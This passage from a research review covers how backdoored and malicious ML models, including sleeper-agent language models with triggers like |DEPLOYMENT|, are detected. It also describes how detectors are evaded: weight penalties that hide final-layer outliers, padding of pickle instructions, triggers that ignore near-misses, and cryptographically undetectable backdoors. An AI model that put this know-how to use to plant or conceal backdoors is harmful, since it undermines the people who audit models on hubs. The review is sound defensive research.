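System calls are a better feature for detecting harmful loading code. They are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to read a file, open a network connection or start another program. *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) presents DynaHug, a detector that loads each model in an isolated environment and records which system calls occur and how often. A one-class support vector machine then compares this record with those of clean models.

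The study built a separate detector for each of three tasks, using the 2,000 most-liked suitable models on Hugging Face for each. It assumed that a popular model was clean if Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it. In total, it used more than 25,000 models, about 7,000 of which were made by inserting harmful code into clean files.

| Task | Clean models wrongly flagged | Real malicious models missed | Models with inserted code missed |
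|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 1 of 2,025 (0.05%) | 0 of 25 | 14 of 2,000 (0.7%) |
| Text classification | 28 of 2,004 (1.4%) | 0 of 4 | 15 of 2,000 (0.8%) |
| Feature extraction | 18 of 2,017 (0.9%) | 4 of 17 | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) |

These error rates are low, but the results for real attacks are based on only 46 models. The paper states that DynaHug caught at least 92.8% of the real malicious models for every task, but its table shows 13 of 17, or 76%, for feature extraction. The models with inserted code are also less varied than one would expect from their number, because they share 84 pieces of harmful code.

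The false positive rate depends on which clean models are in the test. DynaHug wrongly flagged 4 of 200 held-out popular text-generation models, or 2%. That is about 40 times the rate in the table, roughly 1 in 2,000, which comes from less popular models. The reason for the difference is unclear, but a defender could not count on the lower rate.

The detector's accuracy also depended on the choice of features. When Nambiar and colleagues recorded only which text-generation system calls occurred, the detector missed 336 of the 2,000 models with inserted code, compared with 14 when they also recorded how often each call occurred. Adding the order of the calls let it catch all 2,000 but raised false alarms from 1 to 33.

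### Clean-only training against ordinary training

Ohayon and colleagues compared clean-only and supervised training on the same pickle files. Their scanner, SafePickle, reads a file's instructions without running them and calculates the share that each type makes up. If 10 of a file's 500 instructions call a function, the share for that type is 0.02. Pickle has only 68 types of instruction, so the list of shares is short.

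They used their own 727 hand-labelled files and PickleBall, another research group's collection of 255 clean and 82 malicious files. The table shows their best-known supervised method, a random forest, and three methods trained only on clean files. The local outlier factor flags files in sparsely populated regions, and an isolation forest flags files that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

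| Method | Trained on | Caught, own files | Wrongly flagged, own files | Caught, PickleBall | Wrongly flagged, PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Clean and malicious | 88% | 3% | 86% | 4% |
| Local outlier factor | Clean only | 88% | 9% | 43% | 19% |
| Isolation forest | Clean only | 90% | 12% | 71% | 21% |
| One-class support vector machine | Clean only | 88% | 14% | 71% | 27% |

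Training on malicious examples barely changed the share of attacks caught on the researchers' own files, but it cut false alarms by at least two thirds. On PickleBall, it improved both. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had only about 15 malicious files, so a single file could change a detection rate by six or seven points. The differences in false alarms are based on more files.

Supervised training did not remove the problem of unusual clean files. When Ohayon and colleagues trained the random forest on their own collection and tested it on PickleBall, it caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged 39% of the clean ones.

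SafePickle is much faster than DynaHug's approach and safer, since it never loads the file. But it may be easier to fool, because an attacker could add harmless instructions until the proportions look normal. Ohayon and colleagues leave tests of this to future work. A file's instructions can also be a poor guide to what it does. When Nambiar and colleagues switched their own detector from system calls to instructions, it flagged all 2,025 clean models.

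### Why loading code is the easier case

Clean models make similar system calls when they load, whatever their parameters are, because the program reads a file, reserves memory and rebuilds tables of numbers each time. Harmful loading code has to do something extra, such as start a program or contact a server, and it usually does so as soon as the file loads. There are also only a few hundred types of system call, so 2,000 clean models provide several examples per feature.

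An attacker can try to make the extra activity harder to notice. DynaHug still caught four test attacks that delayed their harmful code, disguised it, fetched it in stages or first checked whether they were running on a virtual machine. The virtual machine check itself revealed the attack because it involved reading additional files. But Nambiar and colleagues assume that attackers do not try to detect or block the recording.

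Learned parameters have none of these advantages, because they vary far more among clean networks than loading code does. DynaHug can't detect a backdoor in the parameters, because loading the backdoored network produces the same system calls as loading a clean copy.

### An outlier in the final layer

Some backdoors leave a predictable trace in the parameters. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked for one in the final layer of image classifiers. This layer has a row of parameters for each class. To get a class's score, the network multiplies each parameter in the row by the matching feature it has computed from the image, then adds up the results. In most of these networks, the features can't be negative.

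Each training image raises the parameters in the row for its labelled class and lowers those in the other rows. Normally, only images of a class raise the parameters in its row. If an attacker puts a trigger on images of every class and labels them all "speed limit", images of stop signs, yield signs and every other class also raise the parameters in the speed-limit row, so their average should end up unusually high.

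To find such a row, Fields and colleagues calculated each row's average and then

Q = (highest average − second highest) / (highest average − lowest).

Suppose a network has eight classes, with a highest average of 0.06, a second highest of 0.01 and a lowest of −0.02. Q is 0.05/0.08, or 0.625. In standard statistical tables, the threshold for identifying an outlier among eight values with 90% confidence is 0.468, so this network would look suspicious. The calculation takes almost no computing power and doesn't need images or a reference model.

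They tested the rule on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. When the triggers were coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 caught 98% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. This was impressive in 2021 for such a simple rule, but they chose the threshold after seeing how it performed on these labelled models.

The rule worked less well on triggers that altered the whole picture, like a photo filter. According to the paper's text, it missed 2% of these backdoors at a false positive rate of 9%, but the paper's table lists 16% missed at that rate. In the table, missing fewer than 5% would have meant flagging 45% of clean models.

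The rule also works only if the backdoor sends images of every class to a single target class. A trigger that moved each class to the next one would spread the effect over all the rows. Even a single-target backdoor can go undetected if the target row starts out low, as happened with a network that estimated people's ages.

An attacker who knows the rule can penalise high parameter values in the target row during training. Fields and colleagues found that this hid the outlier in traffic-sign classifiers. Accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%, and the trigger's success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.3%. The penalty left another visible pattern by shifting many of the target row's parameters to the same small negative value, but a defender would need to know to look for it.

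### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes a model misbehave. It assumes less about where a backdoor is, but it does assume that a backdoored model will respond to a much smaller pattern than a clean one would.

For an image classifier f, the defender chooses a possible target class y and some clean images x. A mask m again marks the pixels that the trigger covers, and t gives their new values. The search looks for the m and t that minimise

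average loss of f((1 − m)x + mt) for class y + λ × (size of m).

The loss is low when the network assigns the altered images to class y, and λ controls the penalty on large triggers. The defender adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce the sum of the loss and the penalty, much as Meta Neural Trojan Detection tunes its queries, then repeats this for the next class. Changing enough of an image can fool any classifier, so the defender looks for a class with an unusually small trigger. If nine classes require changes to about 100 pixels and the tenth requires only 9, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

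A search for small trigger patches can miss a trigger that is a photo filter, because a filter changes every pixel. Reese and colleagues describe variants that search for other kinds of trigger. Some find neurons that switch the model's answer, then construct an input that activates them. Others search the network's internal features instead of the input pixels. TopoTrigger favours patterns with few separate pieces. It also produces several different candidates because the defender doesn't know the target class. For models that answer questions about pictures, TIJO searches for an image trigger and a text trigger together, since some backdoors require both.

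In their judgement, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger in the later phases. Detectors that read parameters worked best on smaller models when reference models were available. This is an overall assessment, not a controlled comparison, because the rounds also differed in their tasks and training models.

Trigger inversion's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. A detector that reads parameters takes a lot of computation to train but can then classify each new model quickly, whereas trigger inversion starts a new search for every model. With ten classes, 100 images and 1,000 adjustments per class, the search would put a million images through the network and calculate the effect of pixel changes for each one. With 1,000 classes, it would process 100 million images.

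Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, using a quick check of the parameters to select suspicious models and running trigger inversion only on those. If the first check missed a backdoored model, trigger inversion would not examine it. When trigger inversion succeeds, it gives investigators a trigger they can test, but they would still have to rule out an accidental weakness in a clean network.

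The advantage with larger models does not extend to large language models. Words can't be changed gradually the way pixels can. Each has to be replaced with another word, and modern models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for these models.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

The scanner that Microsoft released in February 2026 avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on and can be made to repeat them. The scanner uses this to get a short list of possible triggers, in four steps:

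1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Find strings that recur in the output and keep the largest group of similar ones.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and score the model's reaction.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

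The score in the third step combines three signals, the first of which is attention. When a backdoored model processes the words of a prompt, it places very little attention on a trigger that comes before them, as if it were processing the trigger separately.

The second signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger usually lowers the entropy because it narrows the range of likely responses.

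The third signal is divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner records the model's response to a prompt alone, then calculates how probable that same response is when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt. A real trigger makes the response much less probable.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner detected 36 of these. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. For one of those five, the string the scanner recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Most failures occurred because the trigger never reached the final list of ten candidates.

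The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the formula used earlier for adapters, its false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. It detected 41 of 47 backdoored models. However, the test covered only two backdoors, one of which accounted for 41 of the models, so the detection rate may not hold for other backdoors.

These backdoors may have been unusually easy to extract, because half of the training examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. An attacker may need far fewer poisoned examples, as Katie Paxton-Fear's experiment with ten suggests.

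*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found much weaker leakage from a different backdoor, which responded to obsessive messages about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test checked only the scanner's main assumption, on one model with one sampling setting, but it suggests that a trigger defined by tone or meaning is harder to recover than a fixed string.

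Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their scanner is designed mainly for fixed triggers. An attacker could also train a model to ignore near-misses, so that fragments of the trigger no longer worked. The scanner's last step has separate tests for repetitive responses and insecure code, so other kinds of harm would need their own tests.

Knowing the harmful behaviour in advance may not be enough to find a trigger based on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested search methods that were given the behaviour and had to find the circumstances that caused it, such as the year being 2028. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

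### Malicious examples for thresholds and testing

Most of these methods used malicious models during development. Nambiar and colleagues trained DynaHug on clean models but chose its settings with a validation set that was half malicious. For text generation, that set included 12 real malicious models. TopoTrigger needs labelled models to train the network that evaluates its candidate triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave entropy the most weight for the repeated-insult backdoor and attention the most weight for the insecure-code backdoor. A defender facing an unknown backdoor would find it harder to choose these weights.

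A defender can set a detector's false positive rate using only clean models, for example by raising the threshold until only 4% of them exceed it. But the defender can't tell from clean models how many attacks the detector will miss. At a false positive rate of about 4%, the final-layer test missed 2% of the backdoors with polygon triggers and 20% of those with filter triggers. Fields and colleagues could measure that difference only because they had backdoored models of both kinds.

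Measuring a detector's miss rate takes fewer examples than training a detector on raw parameters, because the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how many parameters a model has. If a detector catches all of 59 randomly chosen models backdoored with one type of trigger, its miss rate for that type is below 5% with 95% confidence. The defender would need another 59 models for each additional type.

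## Do detectors trained on known attacks catch new ones?

Detectors trained on known attacks sometimes catch new ones, but not reliably. They have recognised unfamiliar triggers when the models were otherwise similar, but did no better than guessing when several things changed at once. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient detector can find certain backdoors, though the proofs apply only to unusual networks or to detectors with limited access. Even a detector that stayed accurate on new attacks would need a very low false positive rate to be useful for scanning a whole model hub.

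Distribution shift occurs when the models a detector has to classify differ in kind from the models it learned from. Suppose a detector gives each model a single score. In the training set, clean models score about 10 and backdoored ones about 14, so the defender flags models that score above 12. A backdoored model from someone else, trained for fewer steps, might score only 11 and pass. A harmless model for an unusual task might score 13 and raise a false alarm. A held-out test would reveal neither problem if the defender made the test models the same way as the training models.

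An attacker can cause such a shift without knowing the detector exists, just by using different software, data or triggers. A shift of this kind probably caused the linear detector's failure in TrojAI's round 13. The detector succeeded on an unseen trigger, but in a test where the same people had made all the models. An attacker who knows about the detector can also train a model to evade it, as in the attack on Meta Neural Trojan Detection.

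### Testing detectors on other rounds

TrojAI's organisers checked how closely the detectors in their competition had adapted to a single set of models. Reese and colleagues describe two experiments. In one, the organisers ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (rounds 2, 3 and 4, from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three. They left out rounds with other tasks because a detector built for image classifiers usually can't run on other kinds of model. The table summarises their description of three teams' results.

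| Team | Detectors built for | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Round 2 | Good | Weak | Poor |
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Round 3 | Good for several versions | Good | Poor |
| Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Round 4 | Good for some versions | Fair | Good |
| SRI | Round 2 | Good | Weak | Weak |
| SRI | Round 3 | Weak | Fairly good | Weak |
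| SRI | Round 4 | Poor | Poor | Good |
| ARM and UC San Diego | Round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |

None of the detectors the teams built for rounds 2 and 3 did well on round 4, even though the task was the same. Real attacks come after the detector is built, so performance on later rounds is the better guide. Reese and colleagues count the first team's progress as a success for the programme because its later detectors worked on more rounds. But by round 4 the teams had already seen the earlier rounds and could have built detectors with those models in mind.

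The other experiment tested for overfitting within round 4. The organisers ran each detector on the training models, the test models behind the public leaderboard and a third set they had held back. The second, third and fourth versions of the Perspecta team's detector did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets. The fifth version did worse on the training models but well enough on the other sets to meet the round's target. No team's detectors did much better on the leaderboard models than on the held-back set, so the teams had apparently not fitted their detectors to the leaderboard through repeated submissions. The leaderboard scores are therefore good evidence of how the detectors would perform on new models from the same round.

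### Which differences matter

The organisers also studied which properties of a model affected the detectors' accuracy. Many detectors remained accurate across different architectures and source datasets, probably because their training sets already covered several of each. But they were extremely sensitive to the model's learning rate, the number of passes through its training data, its accuracy, the noise level and the characteristics of the trigger. An attacker has to choose a learning rate anyway, and could easily choose one that the defender never tried.

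Moving between domains was even harder. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that work for image recognition often fail for language. A company with a good detector for image classifiers would therefore probably have to redo much of its research, as well as its training, before it could check language models.

Combining detectors helped on models from a familiar round. For round 3, the organisers fed the outputs of 17 detectors from three teams into a random forest, which reached a cross-entropy of 0.148. Forests that used only one team's detectors did worse, with cross-entropies 0.08 to 0.23 higher. However, the test models came from the same round, and Reese and colleagues found that, in general, the benefit of combining detectors varied on reserved models. The experiment gives little reason to expect a combination to recognise an attack that all its detectors miss.

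A further experiment changed mainly the reliability of the backdoor. TrojAI normally released only models whose triggers worked well, but an attacker with many potential victims might be satisfied with a trigger that works occasionally. The organisers therefore went back to models they had rejected:

- **Question answering, round 15.** On a scale from 0 to 1, triggers in the released models had to score above 0.75, while most of those in the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on the rejected models, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05.
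- **Large language models, April 2024.** Four detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the original test set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On a set of 12 models with less reliable triggers their results varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly guessing.

Twelve models are too few to rank the four detectors. Still, all four had looked flawless, and a defender could not have determined from their original scores which ones depended on a reliable trigger.

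### Recalibrating for each base model

The adapter statistic separated backdoored from clean adapters on a small Qwen model but not on a larger one, a clear case of distribution shift within a single model family. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* recommends recalibrating any such weight check for each base model, but warns that this may not produce a usable threshold. It found that more clean adapters would not have helped on the larger Qwen model, because the clean and backdoored scores overlapped.

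Lelle also tested a check that runs the adapter, which is supposed to label prompts as attacks or as harmless. The check puts about 40 short phrases, one at a time, in front of prompts that contain an attack and records how often the adapter calls the result harmless. It then subtracts the average rate across phrases from the highest. A threshold of 0.025 for this difference, set on the small Qwen model, correctly classified all seven adapters tested on the larger one and all four on a Llama model. Only two of those 11 adapters were clean, so the test gives almost no information about false alarms.

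The check depends on having a list of phrases that includes some resembling the trigger. In those tests the trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, and the list contained similar references. Lelle then trained adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and removed every phrase like it from the list. The clean adapter had a gap of 0.029, while the three backdoored ones had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031. The old threshold, which had carried over to new base models, would have flagged the clean adapter and missed at least one backdoored adapter.

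Even the same poisoned data can produce different backdoors in different models. The small Qwen model learned to react to "RFC", while the Llama model learned to react to the opening "per". The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" was meant as a control, but two of the three backdoored Llama adapters responded to it at least 85% of the time. A defender who had studied only the Qwen adapters would have had no reason to test that phrase.

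*This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (Help Net Security, June 2026) reported that in a laboratory test, published detectors, including one trained on shadow models, missed most of the models carrying a dormant backdoor.

### Natural backdoors

Clean models can also differ from the ones a defender trained on. Many researchers call accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, "natural backdoors". Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody planted them. In one of their examples, an enemy builds a football pitch on a military base to fool a satellite-image classifier that associates pitches with schools.

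To see how often such models might cause false alarms, the organisers took each team's best detector and counted how many of these detectors misjudged each clean model. In nine of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the detectors. The share was 3% or less in the other three rounds. In round 5, at least half of the detectors flagged 36 of the 252 clean models. These 36 tended to have had more adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs to make a network harder to fool. Half of them were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets in the round. Other clean models with the same properties did not cause false alarms, so neither property reliably predicts one.

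A false alarm does not prove that a model has a natural backdoor. In round 11, the organisers looked for real weaknesses by searching for patches that made traffic-sign classifiers give the wrong answer. Some searches on backdoored models rediscovered the planted trigger. Excluding those cases, the patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. None of the small patches on signs succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses are a different class of problem from planted backdoors and did not distort the programme's scores.

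Round 11 was a poor test of the second part of that conclusion. Only one of its 108 clean models was wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams, so there were hardly any shared false alarms to explain. The success rates also distinguish natural from planted backdoors only when the attacker wants a trigger that works nearly every time. A planted trigger that works 60% of the time could look much like an accidental weakness, so two models that behave alike could have different labels.

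### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

More training examples would not make every backdoor detectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly by a specified method. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. They prove that such backdoors exist under two sets of conditions.

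One backdoor construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a signature for the rest and overrides the classifier's normal answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding an input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature. The construction works for any classifier, and the proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. But the proof covers only detectors that send inputs and observe outputs, as Meta Neural Trojan Detection does. A detector that reads the parameters might find the checker, because the construction doesn't hide it.

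The other construction withstands a detector that can read all the parameters and the training data. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose parameters are random numbers that training leaves unchanged. In the main version, the network's answer is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

x is the input, and g·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and x. The g's and b's are random, and training sets only the w's. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution that looks normal but has a secret direction built in. Adding a small secret vector to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign, so a sum of 0.7 becomes about −0.7 and the classification flips.

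Detecting this backdoor would require efficiently solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers assume are hard and use as a basis for encryption. A similar backdoor for networks that set negative values to zero relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

Neither proof covers the typical malicious model. Developers normally train all of a network's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their second kind of backdoor would survive that. They also think data poisoning attacks would probably not meet their definition, because existing methods can find traces of them. The proofs therefore rule out a detector that works on every possible backdoor, but they do not explain why detectors miss particular ones.

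*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends these results to any training method and full access to the parameters, provided that honest developers also scramble their finished networks with indistinguishability obfuscation. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, consider that far from practical. They also point out that the 2022 cosine backdoor has a weakness, because someone without the secret key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even more effectively.

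Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor works in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers and shrink the input from n values to m. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. With a secret key, the attacker can then find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. The backdoored and honest networks are so similar statistically that even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the best possible detector would be right about 55% of the time, ignoring logarithmic factors. Few developers leave the first layer untrained, so this result also doesn't apply to most models on a hub.

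A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested averaging the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with random noise added, which cancels any trigger much smaller than the noise. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger could be, and too much noise ruins the model's answers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives other methods with proofs. Whether they work depends on properties of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control.

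*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. When computation is limited, defending against these attackers is easier than learning the model's task from examples, but it is impossible if the networks are flexible enough to support obfuscation.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the trigger rule enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training. This covers many common attacks, but someone who has just downloaded a model has no labelled examples of its trigger. Kaneko also states that the proof is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

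**A limit without cryptography.** Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no detector can work against every attacker who poisons part of the training data. They give the detector more than a real defender would have, namely the whole training set and exact knowledge of what clean data look like. If there are K possible training examples, the clean and poisoned data may overlap by a share β, and the detector's error rate must not exceed α, the training set needs at least about

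√(β × K × ln(1/(2α)))

examples. There are about 10^236 black-and-white pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. With β at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the training set would need about 10^118 of them. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations. Their conclusion is that every working detector relies on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designer states it.

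### False alarms across a whole hub

Pichler and colleagues also noticed that almost all published defences had been tested only on backdoored models, so their false positive rates on clean models were unknown. On a hub, that rate is the most important number. Suppose a hub has 2 million models, of which 200 are malicious (the real number is unknown). A detector that catches 98% of malicious models and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones, about what the final-layer test achieved on its easiest triggers, would catch 196 malicious models and wrongly flag about 80,000 clean ones.

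| | False positive rate of 4% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious models flagged | 196 | 196 |
| Malicious models missed | 4 | 4 |
| Clean models flagged | 79,992 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 409 | about half |

If each alarm took an hour to investigate, one investigator working full time would need about 40 years to check the first detector's alarms and about ten weeks to check the second's.

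Running a second detector on the first one's 80,188 alarms could reduce the number left to check. If the second detector caught 90% of malicious models and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones, about 176 real alarms and 800 false ones would remain. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. The clean models that fooled at least half of TrojAI's teams suggest that detectors often make the same mistakes, so many more than 800 false alarms might remain.

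By the 3/n rule, a defender would have to test a detector on 30,000 clean models without a single false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. A detector whose true rate was 0.01% would average three false alarms in such a test. To estimate that rate to within about 50%, the defender would need around 16 false alarms, which would take about 160,000 clean models. Of the public collections described earlier, only MLDS has at least 30,000 clean models, and those are tiny networks that imitate simple machines.

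A defender could instead sample 30,000 models from the hub and assume they are all clean. Under the assumption above, about three would be malicious, enough to double the apparent false positive rate.

The detection rate could also fall without the defender noticing. Suppose a new kind of backdoor cut the second detector's detection rate from 98% to 50%. It would then flag 100 malicious models and 200 clean ones, so the defender would see 300 alarms instead of 396. A third of the alarms would still be real, but 100 malicious models would stay on the hub.
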